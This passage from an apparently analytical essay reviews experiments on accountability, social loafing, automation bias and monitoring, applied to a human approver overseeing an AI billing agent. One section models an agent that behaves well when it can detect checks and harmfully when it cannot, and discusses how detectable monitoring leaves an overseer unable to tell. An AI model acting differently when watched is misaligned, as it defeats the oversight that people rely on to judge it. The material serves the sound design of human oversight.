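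Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to weaken this attachment to a losing course and found that three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the person, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if results fell below it, and evaluating people on how they decided instead of on how things turned out. For the approver, a target might mean that the agent loses its permission after it corrupts two records. She could then withdraw the permission without having to admit that she was wrong to grant it.

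### Approving a drug that would harm some people

*Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) reports the laboratory experiment that most closely matches the position of an overseer who fears blame for permitting harm. Participants judged whether a drug with benefits but also risky side effects was acceptable for the American market. The drug was either already on sale or not yet available, and some participants expected to be accountable for their judgement.

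People were more willing to accept the drug when its risks were lower and its benefits greater. They were particularly reluctant to tolerate risk when they had to answer for their judgement or when the drug had not yet gone on sale. If an unreleased drug posed a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to somebody else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

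These same participants also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so people can be attentive and defensive at the same time. Accountability seems to have made them consider the decision more carefully and also avoid it more often. A company therefore can't conclude from an approver's thoughtful notes that her refusals are sound.

Tetlock and Boettger explain the result by arguing that people generally feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and that accountable people also want to avoid blame. People harmed by the drug can point to the decision to approve it, while those who die without it have no obvious decision to point to.

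The same is largely true of a security patch that the billing agent asks to install, which might prevent several break-ins but stop some customers from receiving invoices. If the approver allows it, those customers will complain about her decision. If she refuses and a break-in follows months later, people will probably blame the attacker. In setting her refusal threshold, she gives more weight to the harm from approving than to the harm from refusing.

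The experiment also suggests that decisions depend on what happens by default, which the threshold formula leaves out. For the same risks and benefits, the formula gives the same answer whether or not the drug is already on sale, but participants treated the two cases differently. In a restricted AI system, nearly every request resembles the unreleased drug, because the agent may not act until the approver agrees. She might refuse to grant a permission that she would have left in place if the agent already had it. A company could test this by giving two groups of overseers the same agent and the same risks, with the permission initially on for one group and off for the other.

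The participants' caution is partly defensible. Tetlock and Boettger note that a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework can be reasonable in another, and many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. This defence is weaker for the approver. If a failed patch and a break-in would do customers equal damage, she has little reason to prefer the break-in.

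The comparison is also limited because the participants were judging a hypothetical drug and could not lose a career over it. They could also pass the decision to someone else. An overseer who is solely accountable may have nobody to pass it to, and could then avoid it only by delaying or refusing. Sole accountability could therefore be more obstructive than the experiment suggests, but the experiment didn't test this.

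### Accountability for work with an automated aid

In the 1990s, NASA supported a research programme on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system despite contrary evidence, whether by accepting its output or by assuming that nothing is wrong when it gives no alert. This research is closer to the task of watching a machine than the studies of political opinions and drug approvals are.

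Skitka's final report on part of this work, in *Automation*, describes a computer task that simulates flying an aircraft. The 80 students who took part used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their plane passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

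The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. These are omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem because the system doesn't point it out. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students made commission errors by following these recommendations an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never did so.

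The students made these mistakes even though they thought the aid was imperfect. They estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it. An overseer can therefore miss an AI system's failures even while doubting the system and performing better with it overall.

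Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability would reduce automation bias. It did, but the effect depended on what participants were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for "any harm" is narrower than either of these, because it covers the approver's misses but not her needless refusals, so the experiment is not good evidence that the manager's warning would work. It fits better with the earlier calculation in which the approver read the log only when both kinds of error counted against her.

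The result didn't fully carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots of aircraft with modern electronic cockpits flew simulated flights that gave them chances to make both kinds of error. Telling them that they were accountable had no significant effect. Their performance was related to whether they reported feeling accountable, but the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data.

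*Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 conference abstract from the same group (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues), reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, because a pilot who checks everything may describe herself as accountable for that reason. Pilots also work under strict professional standards, so the prospect of one more interview may have added little. If so, a manager's warning would have less effect on a conscientious approver than on a student in a laboratory.

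Wilkins found only two earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation, the one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and another from 2017. He added a small experiment in which 40 people played a computer game alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in the separate scores of the player and the partner, because of accountability or perhaps just the knowledge that someone was recording the game. They did not differ significantly in the combined score of player and partner, or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

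Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested something closer to the manager's warning. Participants used an AI-based dashboard to choose which job applicants would advance to the next round. Before they started, one group received general information about the system, another was told that it could make errors, and a third was told that they were responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues expected the last two messages to make people check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly.

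In an experiment on selecting applicants, participants checked more when they were told about the system's errors, but not when they were told they were responsible. Those who checked more also chose better-suited applicants. The instruction about responsibility was a weak form of accountability, since it did not tell participants that anyone would question them, but many organisations do little more when they name an overseer. The experiment suggests that a manager who wants an approver to read an agent's log would do better to tell her how the agent tends to fail than to tell her she is responsible.

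### Judging the decision or judging the result

In their list, Lerner and Tetlock favour an audience that cares about how people decide. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews the experiments behind this preference. Process accountability has led people to search for information more thoroughly, stay more alert and abandon failing projects sooner. In a study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), it also made their probability estimates better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. Good calibration matters to an approver because she must estimate a request's risk before comparing that risk with any threshold.

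Researchers have two main explanations for the advantage of process accountability over outcome accountability. The first is that outcome accountability may cause so much stress that people think rigidly, whereas process accountability reassures them that they will be safe if they follow a defensible procedure. The second is that process accountability gives people some idea of what to do, whereas an approver who is told only to get good results isn't told which part of the log to read.

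The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability in the simpler tasks, where each cue added a fixed amount to the answer. This advantage disappeared in the more complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depended on another. Patil and colleagues interpret the same work more strongly, as showing that outcome accountability improved performance on the complex tasks.

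De Langhe and colleagues attribute the difference to how people solve each kind of problem. Process accountability improves step-by-step analysis, which is enough when the cues simply add up. It doesn't improve the ability to recognise a case by its resemblance to earlier ones, which is more useful when the cues interact. The cues probably interact in many of the requests the approver reviews. A deletion command is harmless on a test copy and disastrous on the live database, and an approver using a checklist that gives every deletion the same number of risk points would misjudge both.

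Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory findings apply to real organisations. Most of the experiments told participants that someone would judge their reasoning but didn't tell them what good reasoning was, so they had to think broadly to be safe. Companies usually do specify what they count as good reasoning. An overseer who knows that her manager wants six boxes ticked can tick them and stop thinking, even if the procedure is bad.

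They also suspect that the experiments treated participants under process accountability in a friendlier way. These participants typically heard that someone would interview them about how they had decided, which may have made them feel respected. Those under outcome accountability sometimes met nobody and just received a bonus for correct answers. Even a small change of wording could matter, such as "help us to understand" instead of "justify". The manager's "Any harm will be yours" combines outcome accountability with an unfriendly message, so if it backfires, it will be hard to tell which was the cause.

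IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, sponsored a forecasting tournament that allowed a longer and more realistic comparison. For ten months in 2014 and 2015, 1,850 people estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. Researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, for the quality of their reasoning or for both equally. The reasoning score was based partly on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and partly on other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations.

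The error score in the table runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. Someone who always gave each of two options a 50% chance would score 0.5.

| What forecasters answered for | Error score of the group's averaged forecasts | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.33 | 10.6% |

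Forecasters accountable for accuracy made the best forecasts, and their lead over those accountable for reasoning grew during the season. Those accountable for reasoning wrote the most persuasive explanations. Readers who changed a forecast made it more accurate 85 per cent of the time, whichever group had written the explanation, so persuasion was useful here. Forecasters accountable for both came close to the best group on each measure. A group with no accountability did much worse, with an error score of 0.41. That gap is less reliable because its members had joined the tournament by a different route.

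This is the best evidence for judging an overseer partly by results, but the forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month, on questions that all had clear answers. An approver gets feedback like this on routine mistakes, such as a database repair that fails the same afternoon. She rarely gets it on disasters, which may not happen for years, and she gets none on most of the requests she refuses, because nobody finds out what the agent would have done. For those decisions, there is little to judge except her reasons, and her written explanations can also help developers fix the agent.

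## Experiments comparing one monitor with two

A company that holds its approver accountable for her decisions must still choose whether she works alone or with a colleague. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have studied this choice in a series of experiments on social loafing among people who monitor automation. Social loafing is the drop in a person's effort when several people share a task and nobody can easily see what each contributes. The results are the strongest evidence for putting one person in charge.

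### A simulated chemical plant

Cymek and colleagues had 36 people, all but one of them students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants used mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves in the right order to exchange coolant, and monitored an automated system that controlled reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. The researchers led participants to believe that the system was reliable but not perfect. It actually made no mistakes, because the researchers wanted participants to come to trust it as much as they would a real system that almost never fails.

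Participants had to click buttons to see the raw readings for each chamber. Two readings defined each possible state, so a full cross-check took two clicks. Anyone who found a wrong diagnosis was supposed to switch the chamber to manual control. A chamber disappeared after five seconds if the participant didn't start a check, and each click added three seconds.

The researchers told one group that they would do all three tasks alone. They told the other group that a partner at the next workstation would monitor the same chambers and that only the pair's joint performance would count, so if one partner caught an error, both would get credit. Partners couldn't see each other's screens and weren't allowed to talk.

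| | Chambers fully checked (of 144) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| Each person in a pair | 84.56 | 59% |
| The pair together | 125.00 | 87% |
| Two independent monitors at the solo rate (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

People in pairs each checked a quarter fewer chambers than people working alone, a bigger drop than the 15 per cent Sagan assumed in his argument against adding guards. Together, a pair checked about 13 more chambers than one person, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two people who each independently check 59 per cent of chambers would cover 83 per cent between them. The pairs covered slightly more than that, so they fell short of 95 per cent because each person checked less, not because both kept checking the same chambers.

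The gap also widened during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people in pairs checked slightly less. Pairs were ahead in roughly the first eight minutes, then lost most of their lead. Nobody knows whether the decline would continue over the months an approver spends in the job.

Participants who worked in pairs knew that they shared responsibility, but they reported feeling as motivated and as liable for the monitoring as people who worked alone. If a manager asked two approvers whether they were taking the job seriously, both would probably say yes.

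The sample was small, with only nine pairs if half of the participants worked in pairs. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the pairs' true advantage, calculated from the reported test, runs from 6 fewer chambers to 31 more. That range includes the 25 extra chambers that two independent monitors would have checked, so the experiment is much better evidence that individuals loaf than that a second monitor is useless. Two earlier experiments with a similar task, by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey and colleagues (2013), also found that people checked less when they believed a partner was monitoring too. People who worked alone in these studies checked nearly everything, so the studies could not show whether a pair would do better.

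### Being alone or being identifiable

Unlike the people who worked alone in the chemical plant, members of a pair could rely on a partner to catch errors they overlooked, and they knew that nobody would evaluate them individually. Either difference could explain why they checked less. If people check less because they have a partner, the software company should have one approver. If they check less because nobody can tell who did what, it could have two approvers and keep a record of what each one checks.

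Dietlind Cymek separated these explanations in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which reports two experiments with a similar mix of tasks. Some participants worked alone. Others worked in pairs and were told, as before, that only the team's performance mattered. A third group also worked in pairs but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards.

Members of pairs without individual feedback loafed again, each making fewer checks and finding 25 per cent fewer automation failures than a person working alone. Together, the two performed no better than one person. Members of pairs who expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, so together they did better than one person.

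These participants still had a partner who might catch whatever they missed, so being the only monitor can't have been necessary for full effort. Expecting someone to look at their individual results was enough. The feedback was a very mild form of accountability, since nobody had to justify a decision or stood to lose anything. It's less clear whether being the only monitor is sufficient, because the experiments didn't include people who worked alone and believed that nobody would ever examine their performance. An approver whose manager takes an interest only after a disaster is in roughly that situation.

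Individual feedback also removes the protection in the earlier calculation, where an approver stopped reading the log because a colleague's diligence shielded her from the penalty. If the company examines what each approver opened and caught, her colleague's good work doesn't make up for the logs she left unread.

### Checks made one after another

Two approvers would often work in sequence, with the second reviewing requests that the first has already cleared. Cymek and Manzey (2022), in *Sequential human redundancy*, studied this arrangement in two experiments on quality control in chemical production, again alongside two other tasks. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, summarises the results. Neither checker loafed when the second couldn't see the first's verdicts. When the second could see them, and the first was almost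 always right, the second checked much less and missed more defects. First checkers kept up their effort in both experiments, and pairs always found more defects than people working alone.

The second checker's behaviour was partly a reasonable response to experience. Checking takes work, and it seems to achieve little when the first checker has been right many times in a row. This fits an older study by Conte and Jacobs (1997), in which people spent less time reviewing a document and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague had reviewed it, but not after a less reliable one had. An excellent first checker may therefore make the second careless, unless the second has to decide before seeing the first's decision.

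The first inspector can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The others were told a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and they saw its marks around the defects. The marks were correct and complete for the first 240 boards. In the last 80, the robot missed five defects.

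The researchers analysed results from 42 people. Those who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects, and those who worked after the robot found 3.30. The two groups uncovered about the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said they felt responsible for the task. The researchers suspect that people working after the robot looked at the defects without noticing them. If so, a company can't measure an approver's attention by recording which logs she opened and for how long.

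This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The reported p-value of .029 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a value just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The people who worked after the robot had also gone through 240 boards with no unmarked defects, while those who worked alone had been finding defects all along. People tend to miss things they rarely come across, as Cymek notes about cancer screening and baggage checks. Lack of practice, or the rarity of unmarked defects, could therefore explain the result without any social loafing.

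Whichever explanation is right, the finding casts doubt on the idea that a company can prevent inattention by naming one person, because only one human in the robot condition was responsible for catching the robot's misses. Similarly, a lone approver with no colleague to rely on can still rely on the billing agent if it labels its own requests as safe or risky and its labels have been right for months.

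### Needless interventions

Most of these results concern how much people check and how many failures they find. An overseer who is solely accountable might also intervene more often when nothing is wrong. The first chemical-plant experiment could have tested this, because the automation never failed and any switch to manual control would have been unnecessary. Cymek and colleagues logged every click, but their published results cover only the checks. The circuit-board results also leave out marks people placed on sound parts of a board.

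An older American experiment did count one kind of needless action, obeying false instructions. Skitka gave the simulated flying task described earlier to 48 people working alone and 48 crews of two, with six unannounced events and six false instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the events and obeyed 3.25 of the instructions. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the published version, confirms that crews were as likely as individuals to make each kind of error. Warning people about these errors in training, however, reduced the average number of false instructions they obeyed to 2.59, from 3.84 with ordinary training.

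In that experiment, participants working alone showed no sign of taking more needless action than crews of two. The result applies only loosely to the approver, because participants acted needlessly when they trusted the machine, while an approver who refuses harmless requests does so because she distrusts it. The crews also didn't have two full monitors, since the second member had multiplication problems to solve and couldn't press the buttons.

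Cymek's 2024 experiments come closer. Participants inspected 320 simulated breast X-rays for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and had to ignore the letter F. There were only 36 Es. The images were blurred except where participants moved the mouse, so the computer could record how much they searched. Marking anything other than an E counted as a false alarm, which corresponds to a needless refusal.

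In the first experiment, members of a pair inspected the same images without seeing each other's marks. Each member searched as long and as widely as a person working alone, and didn't differ significantly in Es found or false alarms. So sole responsibility made people neither more diligent nor stricter. Together, a pair found 71 per cent of the Es, compared with 40 per cent for one person, and raised 3.00 false alarms instead of 1.60. The near-doubling of false alarms matches the earlier calculation for two approvers who can each block a request. If each of the 288 images without an E counts as one chance for a false alarm, d′ is about 2.9 for a pair and 2.3 for one person, so the pairs were better at telling targets from harmless shapes, not just more willing to raise an alarm.

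In the second experiment, the first inspectors knew that a colleague would see their marks. The second inspectors believed they were seeing the first inspector's marks, but the researchers had scripted them. These marks were all correct for the first 240 images, but the last 80, which contained nine Es, had no marks.

| | Seconds per image | Es found in the last 80 images (of 9) | False alarms in all 320 images |
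|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.05 | 0.42 |
| Pair, combined | 16.0 | 6.06 | 4.28 |

People working alone raised significantly more false alarms than second inspectors but didn't find significantly more Es. This is the only result here that suggests a lone monitor is stricter, and the difference is small, roughly one extra false alarm in 320 images. It might also have more to do with the second inspectors, who had a reliable colleague's marks to go by and little reason to add their own.

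The first inspectors had the most false alarms, though not significantly more than people working alone. Cymek suggests that they may have worked harder because they expected a colleague to evaluate their work. They may also have marked doubtful shapes more freely because the next person could remove a mistaken mark. Similarly, an approver who can pass a doubtful request to a colleague might flag more requests than she would if her own refusal were final.

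Loafing was also milder here than in the chemical plant experiment. Second inspectors searched for less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Cymek thinks this may be because the inspectors had no other tasks, whereas the chemical plant participants had two. An approver who handles requests between other duties is more like the chemical plant participants.

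Cymek excluded anyone who raised false alarms on more than a fifth of the images without a target. This is sensible in a study of effort, since such people may have misunderstood the task, but it makes the experiments less informative about strictness because it also removes the most overcautious participants. The rule excluded 3 of the 42 people working alone and 4 of the 82 working in pairs, which is too few to compare the two groups.

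She concludes that double checking is most useful where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, where one person misses a lot, and where checkers have no other task at the same time. It may not be worthwhile where the two errors are about equally bad. Since nearly all of the billing agent's requests are harmless, even a small rise in the rate of needless refusals could delay a lot of work.

None of the participants risked punishment for mistakes, which limits how far the false-alarm results apply to the manager's warning. Those in the X-ray experiments got 20 euros whatever they marked, and nobody threatened them with blame for a missed E. Participants who worked alone had no manager who would punish misses and overlook needless refusals. The experiments therefore support the claim that people check more when their own effort is visible, but they don't show whether a person who fears for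 her job would check more, refuse more or do both.

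## Experiments on supervisors who watch and restrict others

An approver who fears blame might come to treat the billing agent as an opponent. The hostile officials in Prendergast's model already have that attitude when they take the job. Some experiments suggest that supervising can also create distrust, or at least sustain it.

### Why watching can stop trust from growing

In 1958, the psychologist Lloyd Strickland asked people to play a supervisor and judge two fictitious subordinates who did similar work. The supervisor monitored one more than the other. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) reports that participants placed more trust in the subordinate they had monitored less.

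The usual explanation is that constant watching keeps a supervisor from learning whether a worker would do good work without it. When a worker she rarely checks does good work, the most likely reason is that he was willing to do it. If she watches him constantly, she can't tell whether he was willing or worked only because she was there, so she gives him less credit. Because she is still unsure of him, she keeps watching, which leaves her just as unsure about the good work he does next month. She could find out only by not watching him, which her doubts keep her from doing.

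Rules can have the same effect as watching. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Malhotra and Murnighan in which people who saw someone behave well under a contract credited the contract. Similarly, if the billing agent can't send data out of the company without permission, the approver can't tell from a year without a leak whether the agent would leak data if it could.

Suppose the approver thinks the agent is equally likely to be sound or to misbehave when nobody is checking. A sound agent gets through 99 per cent of weeks without a harmful action. An unsound one does equally well when it can tell that she is checking, but gets through only 70 per cent of weeks when it can't. After ten clean weeks of open checks, she should still put the chance that the agent is sound at 50 per cent, because both kinds of agent are equally likely to produce that record. After ten clean weeks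 of checks that the agent couldn't detect, she should put it at 97 per cent.

Openly watching a worker does not reduce a supervisor's suspicion, but it gives her no reason to become more suspicious. Strickland's result fits this because he compared two workers, and his participants may have come to trust one more while their opinion of the other stayed the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that watching can keep trust from growing, but much weaker evidence that it makes a supervisor hostile.

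### Supervisors who trust too easily

Schweitzer and colleagues found the opposite mistake. In their first experiment, 160 people played a repeated game in pairs. One player, the truster, began each round with five points and could pass some of them to a partner. The passed points quadrupled, and the partner decided how many to send back. The truster saw what the partner had done only in rounds that a computer picked at random. In about half of the pairs, both players knew beforehand which rounds these were.

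Partners who had this warning cooperated in 88 per cent of the rounds that the truster would see and 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Trusters barely adjusted, passing points in 94 per cent of visible rounds and 83 per cent of hidden ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Trusting earned them an average return of over 80 per cent in visible rounds. In hidden rounds they lost points on average, though the loss wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

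Two later experiments in Singapore used a simpler game. The truster could keep six dollars or pass them to a partner, in which case they became 18 dollars. The partner then either split the money evenly or kept it all, so passing pays only if partners share at least two-thirds of the time. In one experiment, some trusters could also see a table of what other pairs had done, including in hidden rounds. The table showed that partners shared much less often when nobody was watching. These trusters still passed their money in 49 per cent of hidden rounds, although their own partners shared in only 26 per cent. Trusters without the table passed their money in 47 per cent of hidden rounds.

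Schweitzer and colleagues tested whether the trusters were passing money to build goodwill, knowing that they would lose some of it. They paid some trusters for accurate forecasts of what their partners would do. Of the wrong forecasts about hidden rounds, 83 per cent were too optimistic, so misjudgement explains at least part of the trust.

Strickland's participants supervised two workers side by side, so the difference in monitoring was hard to overlook. The trusters had a single partner whose visible conduct was mostly good. The approver is more like the trusters, since she deals with one agent and nearly everything she knows about it comes from conduct she controls. She may therefore trust it too much. But the trusters stood to gain from trusting and nobody would blame them for a loss, whereas the approver gains little if the agent is reliable and takes the blame if it isn't.

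One result of the first experiment resembles Strickland's. Among pairs whose partners had no warning, trusters who saw the outcome of about four rounds in five passed points in 80 per cent of rounds, compared with 94 per cent for those who saw about two in five, even though the more closely watched partners cooperated more. This comparison involves only 37 pairs and has a p-value of .04, so it is only weak evidence that frequent checking can reduce trust in people who are behaving better.

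### The hidden costs of control

An approver restricts the agent as well as watching it. In an experiment published in 2006, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied how people respond to a restriction. An employer first chooses whether to set a minimum amount that a worker must give. The worker then decides how many of 120 units of experimental money to give the employer, who receives two units for each one given. A minimum guarantees the employer something, but some workers who would have given more give less in response. Falk and Kosfeld called this loss a hidden cost of control.

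Whether control benefits the employer depends on how many workers react this way and how strongly. Suppose the minimum is 10 and the employer receives twice what a worker gives. A selfish worker who would have given nothing now gives 10, so the employer gains 20. If a generous worker cuts a gift of 30 to the minimum, the employer loses 40, and control helps only when selfish workers outnumber generous ones by more than two to one. If the generous worker cuts the gift only to 25, the employer loses 10, and control helps unless generous workers outnumber selfish ones by more than two to one.

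Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner and Ziegelmeyer, 2007) reported a failure to replicate the result of the treatment with a medium-sized minimum. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2025), which first appeared in 2012, repeated the experiment four more times and largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists that outcome as "mixed". It seems safe to say that some people give less when an employer restricts them, but not that restricting people usually backfires.

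Falk and Kosfeld's result depends on how the workers reacted, and a company can't assume that an AI agent will react the same way. A system trained on human writing might respond to signs of distrust, but someone would have to test it to find out. The approver's colleagues are more like the workers in the experiment. If they resent her refusals, they may stop volunteering the background she needs to judge a request, or they may bypass her.

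A restriction can also make an agent perform worse even when it causes no resentment. For example, the approver might react to an incident by cutting off the agent's access to current customer addresses. The agent then sends invoices to old addresses, and she takes these errors as proof that she was right to distrust and restrict it, although the restriction caused them.

The employers in the game answered to nobody, so it can't show whether fear of blame would make them impose the minimum more often.

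### Teachers who answer for their pupils' results

Research on teachers comes closer to that question, because teachers often answer to their superiors for what their pupils do. Reeve (2009), in *Why Teachers Adopt a Controlling Motivating Style Toward Students*, describes a controlling teacher as one who considers only her own point of view, intrudes on what pupils are doing, and pressures them to think, feel or behave in a particular way. She gives orders without reasons, is impatient for the right answer, and responds to complaints by asserting her authority. Reeve attributes this style to pressure from above, such as administrators' demands; from below, such as passive pupils; and from within, through the teacher's own personality.

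Survey evidence fits part of this account. Roth and Assor (2007) cite a study by Pelletier and colleagues (2002) in which teachers who felt more pressure from above and below were less self-determined in their work. This is a correlation, and teachers who dislike their jobs may notice more pressure.

In a 1982 experiment, Deci, Spiegel and Ryan told some teachers they were responsible for making sure their students met performance standards, and told others there were no standards. The first group talked more, criticised more, gave more commands and allowed less choice. This is the most direct evidence that being responsible for someone else's performance makes a person harsher towards them.

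Flink, Boggiano and Barrett (1990), in *Controlling Teaching Strategies*, used a similar manipulation with 15 fourth-grade teachers and 267 of their pupils in Colorado. The researchers asked seven teachers only to help the children learn to solve word puzzles and put pictures in order. They told the other eight to ensure that the children performed well, adding, "It is a teacher's responsibility to make sure that students perform up to standards." Each teacher then taught small groups for ten minutes, and a researcher who didn't know which instructions the teacher had received tested the children afterwards.

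| Task | Average score, teachers asked to help | Average score, teachers told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 2.42 | 1.82 |
| Picture sequences | 6.16 | 5.70 |
| Spatial task that nobody had taught | 4.74 | 4.39 |

The differences on the word puzzles and the spatial task were statistically significant, but the difference on the picture sequences wasn't. According to Flink and colleagues, the pupils did worse only when a teacher was both under pressure and teaching in a controlling way. That finding is based on video of just 13 teachers, six of them under pressure.

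Flink and colleagues also point out that in the 1982 results, pupils of the more controlling teachers solved more problems during the lesson but fewer without help. Some of their success may have come from the teachers' hints. Similarly, if the approver corrects and blocks the billing agent's requests all day, the agent's record could look good but be weak evidence of how it would perform with fewer limits.

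The harm to pupils probably doesn't apply to AI. Reeve attributes it to a loss of interest and of any sense of choice, and a company has no reason to assume that its billing agent has either. The change in the teachers is more likely to apply to people who oversee AI, because it came from what the teachers had heard about their own responsibility. An approver under the same pressure might refuse requests without giving reasons, leaving the developers with less information for fixing the agent.

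Neither experiment compared a teacher who was solely responsible for meeting a standard with one who shared the responsibility. Strickland, Schweitzer and colleagues, and Falk and Kosfeld didn't make that comparison either. Both teacher experiments also changed two things at once, whether teachers had a standard to meet and whether they were responsible for meeting it. The claim that sole accountability makes overseers adversarial is therefore an extrapolation from studies of other kinds of pressure. To test it directly, researchers would have to keep the standard and the penalty the same and vary only whether a second person was also held responsible for the result.

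### Threat and rigidity

In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity thesis, which gives a more general reason to expect rigid overseers. They argued that people and organisations under threat take in less information, fall back on familiar responses and concentrate control in fewer hands. If they are right, an approver who feared for her job would read less of the log and insist on making more decisions herself.

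The experiments on accountability only partly support this. The insecure decision makers in Fox and Staw's study, who stuck with a failing policy, look rigid, and the teachers who gave more commands were taking more control. But accountable participants in the drug experiment thought in more complex ways and were more inclined to pass the decision on rather than keep control of it. Those participants had little to lose, so they may not have felt threatened.

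Rigidity can also make an overseer too lenient. An approver who has cleared thousands of harmless requests is used to approving them. If a threat makes her fall back on habit, she may approve a dangerous request that a calmer person would have stopped. A company could therefore be wrong to expect that fear will make its overseer too cautious.

### Justified caution and distrust that sustains itself

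Strickland's mechanism can arise with a machine because it requires only an overseer and good conduct that has two possible explanations, not a worker with feelings. With an AI agent, the less flattering explanation, that it behaves well because it is being watched, may also be correct. In the first experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, 71 per cent of partners who knew when the truster could see them cooperated more in those rounds. An approver who suspects that an agent might also behave differently when unobserved avoids the trusters' mistake.

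The approver's caution is justified if some evidence she could realistically get would change her mind, and if she acts on that evidence when it comes. The table continues the earlier example with ten clean weeks of checks. The last column gives the weekly chance of a harmful action if she then lifts the limits and stops checking.

| Checks that an unsound agent can detect | Chance that the agent is sound | Chance of harm in a week without limits |
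|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 15.5% |
| Half | 83% | 5.9% |
| None | 97% | 1.9% |

Suppose a harmful week would cost the company 100 and a week of needless limits would cost it 5, which gives the same 4.8 per cent threshold as before. The company should keep the limits in the first two cases and lift them in the third. It is reasonable for an approver to keep the limits, even after ten clean weeks, because she thinks the agent can detect half of her checks.

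A supervisor's distrust of an agent will persist if she takes every result as support for it. She sees a clean week as proof that the limits are working, a harmful action as proof that the agent is dangerous, and a clean result in a disguised test as proof that the agent saw through the disguise. The last conclusion is hard to dismiss because it is sometimes true. She can guard against fooling herself by writing down, before each test, how likely she thinks the agent is to detect it and what would change that estimate. If she is always certain that the agent will detect the test, however well the testers hide it, she can't learn from any test that her distrust is mistaken.

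A strong reaction to one failure isn't a sign of this kind of distrust. If the agent does something harmful in one of the ten undetectable checks, the chance that it is sound falls from 97 per cent to 43 per cent, slightly below its starting level. The trusters in Singapore also gave bad conduct more weight than good. Each cooperative act they saw made them about 4 percentage points more likely to trust their partner in a hidden round, while each betrayal made them 15 to 17 points less likely.

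Lopsided blame can produce the same behaviour without any hostility. The approver who bore the full consequences of misses but few of the consequences of refusals had a threshold of 0.5 per cent. In this example, even an agent that is certainly sound has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm in a given week, so she would keep the limits whatever the tests showed. She would seem to have a grudge against the agent to the departments waiting for its work, but a more trusting person who faced the same penalties would make the same decision.

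## Experiments on who is blamed when overseen AI fails

The approver's penalties depend on what other people think of her decisions, so before she rules on a request, she has to guess how her manager, a court or the public would judge her if it went wrong. Researchers study such judgements by giving people short descriptions of an accident, varying one detail and asking who deserves the blame. Very few of these experiments measure what the overseer does.

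### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish thinks operators can end up with the blame even when no one is looking for a scapegoat.

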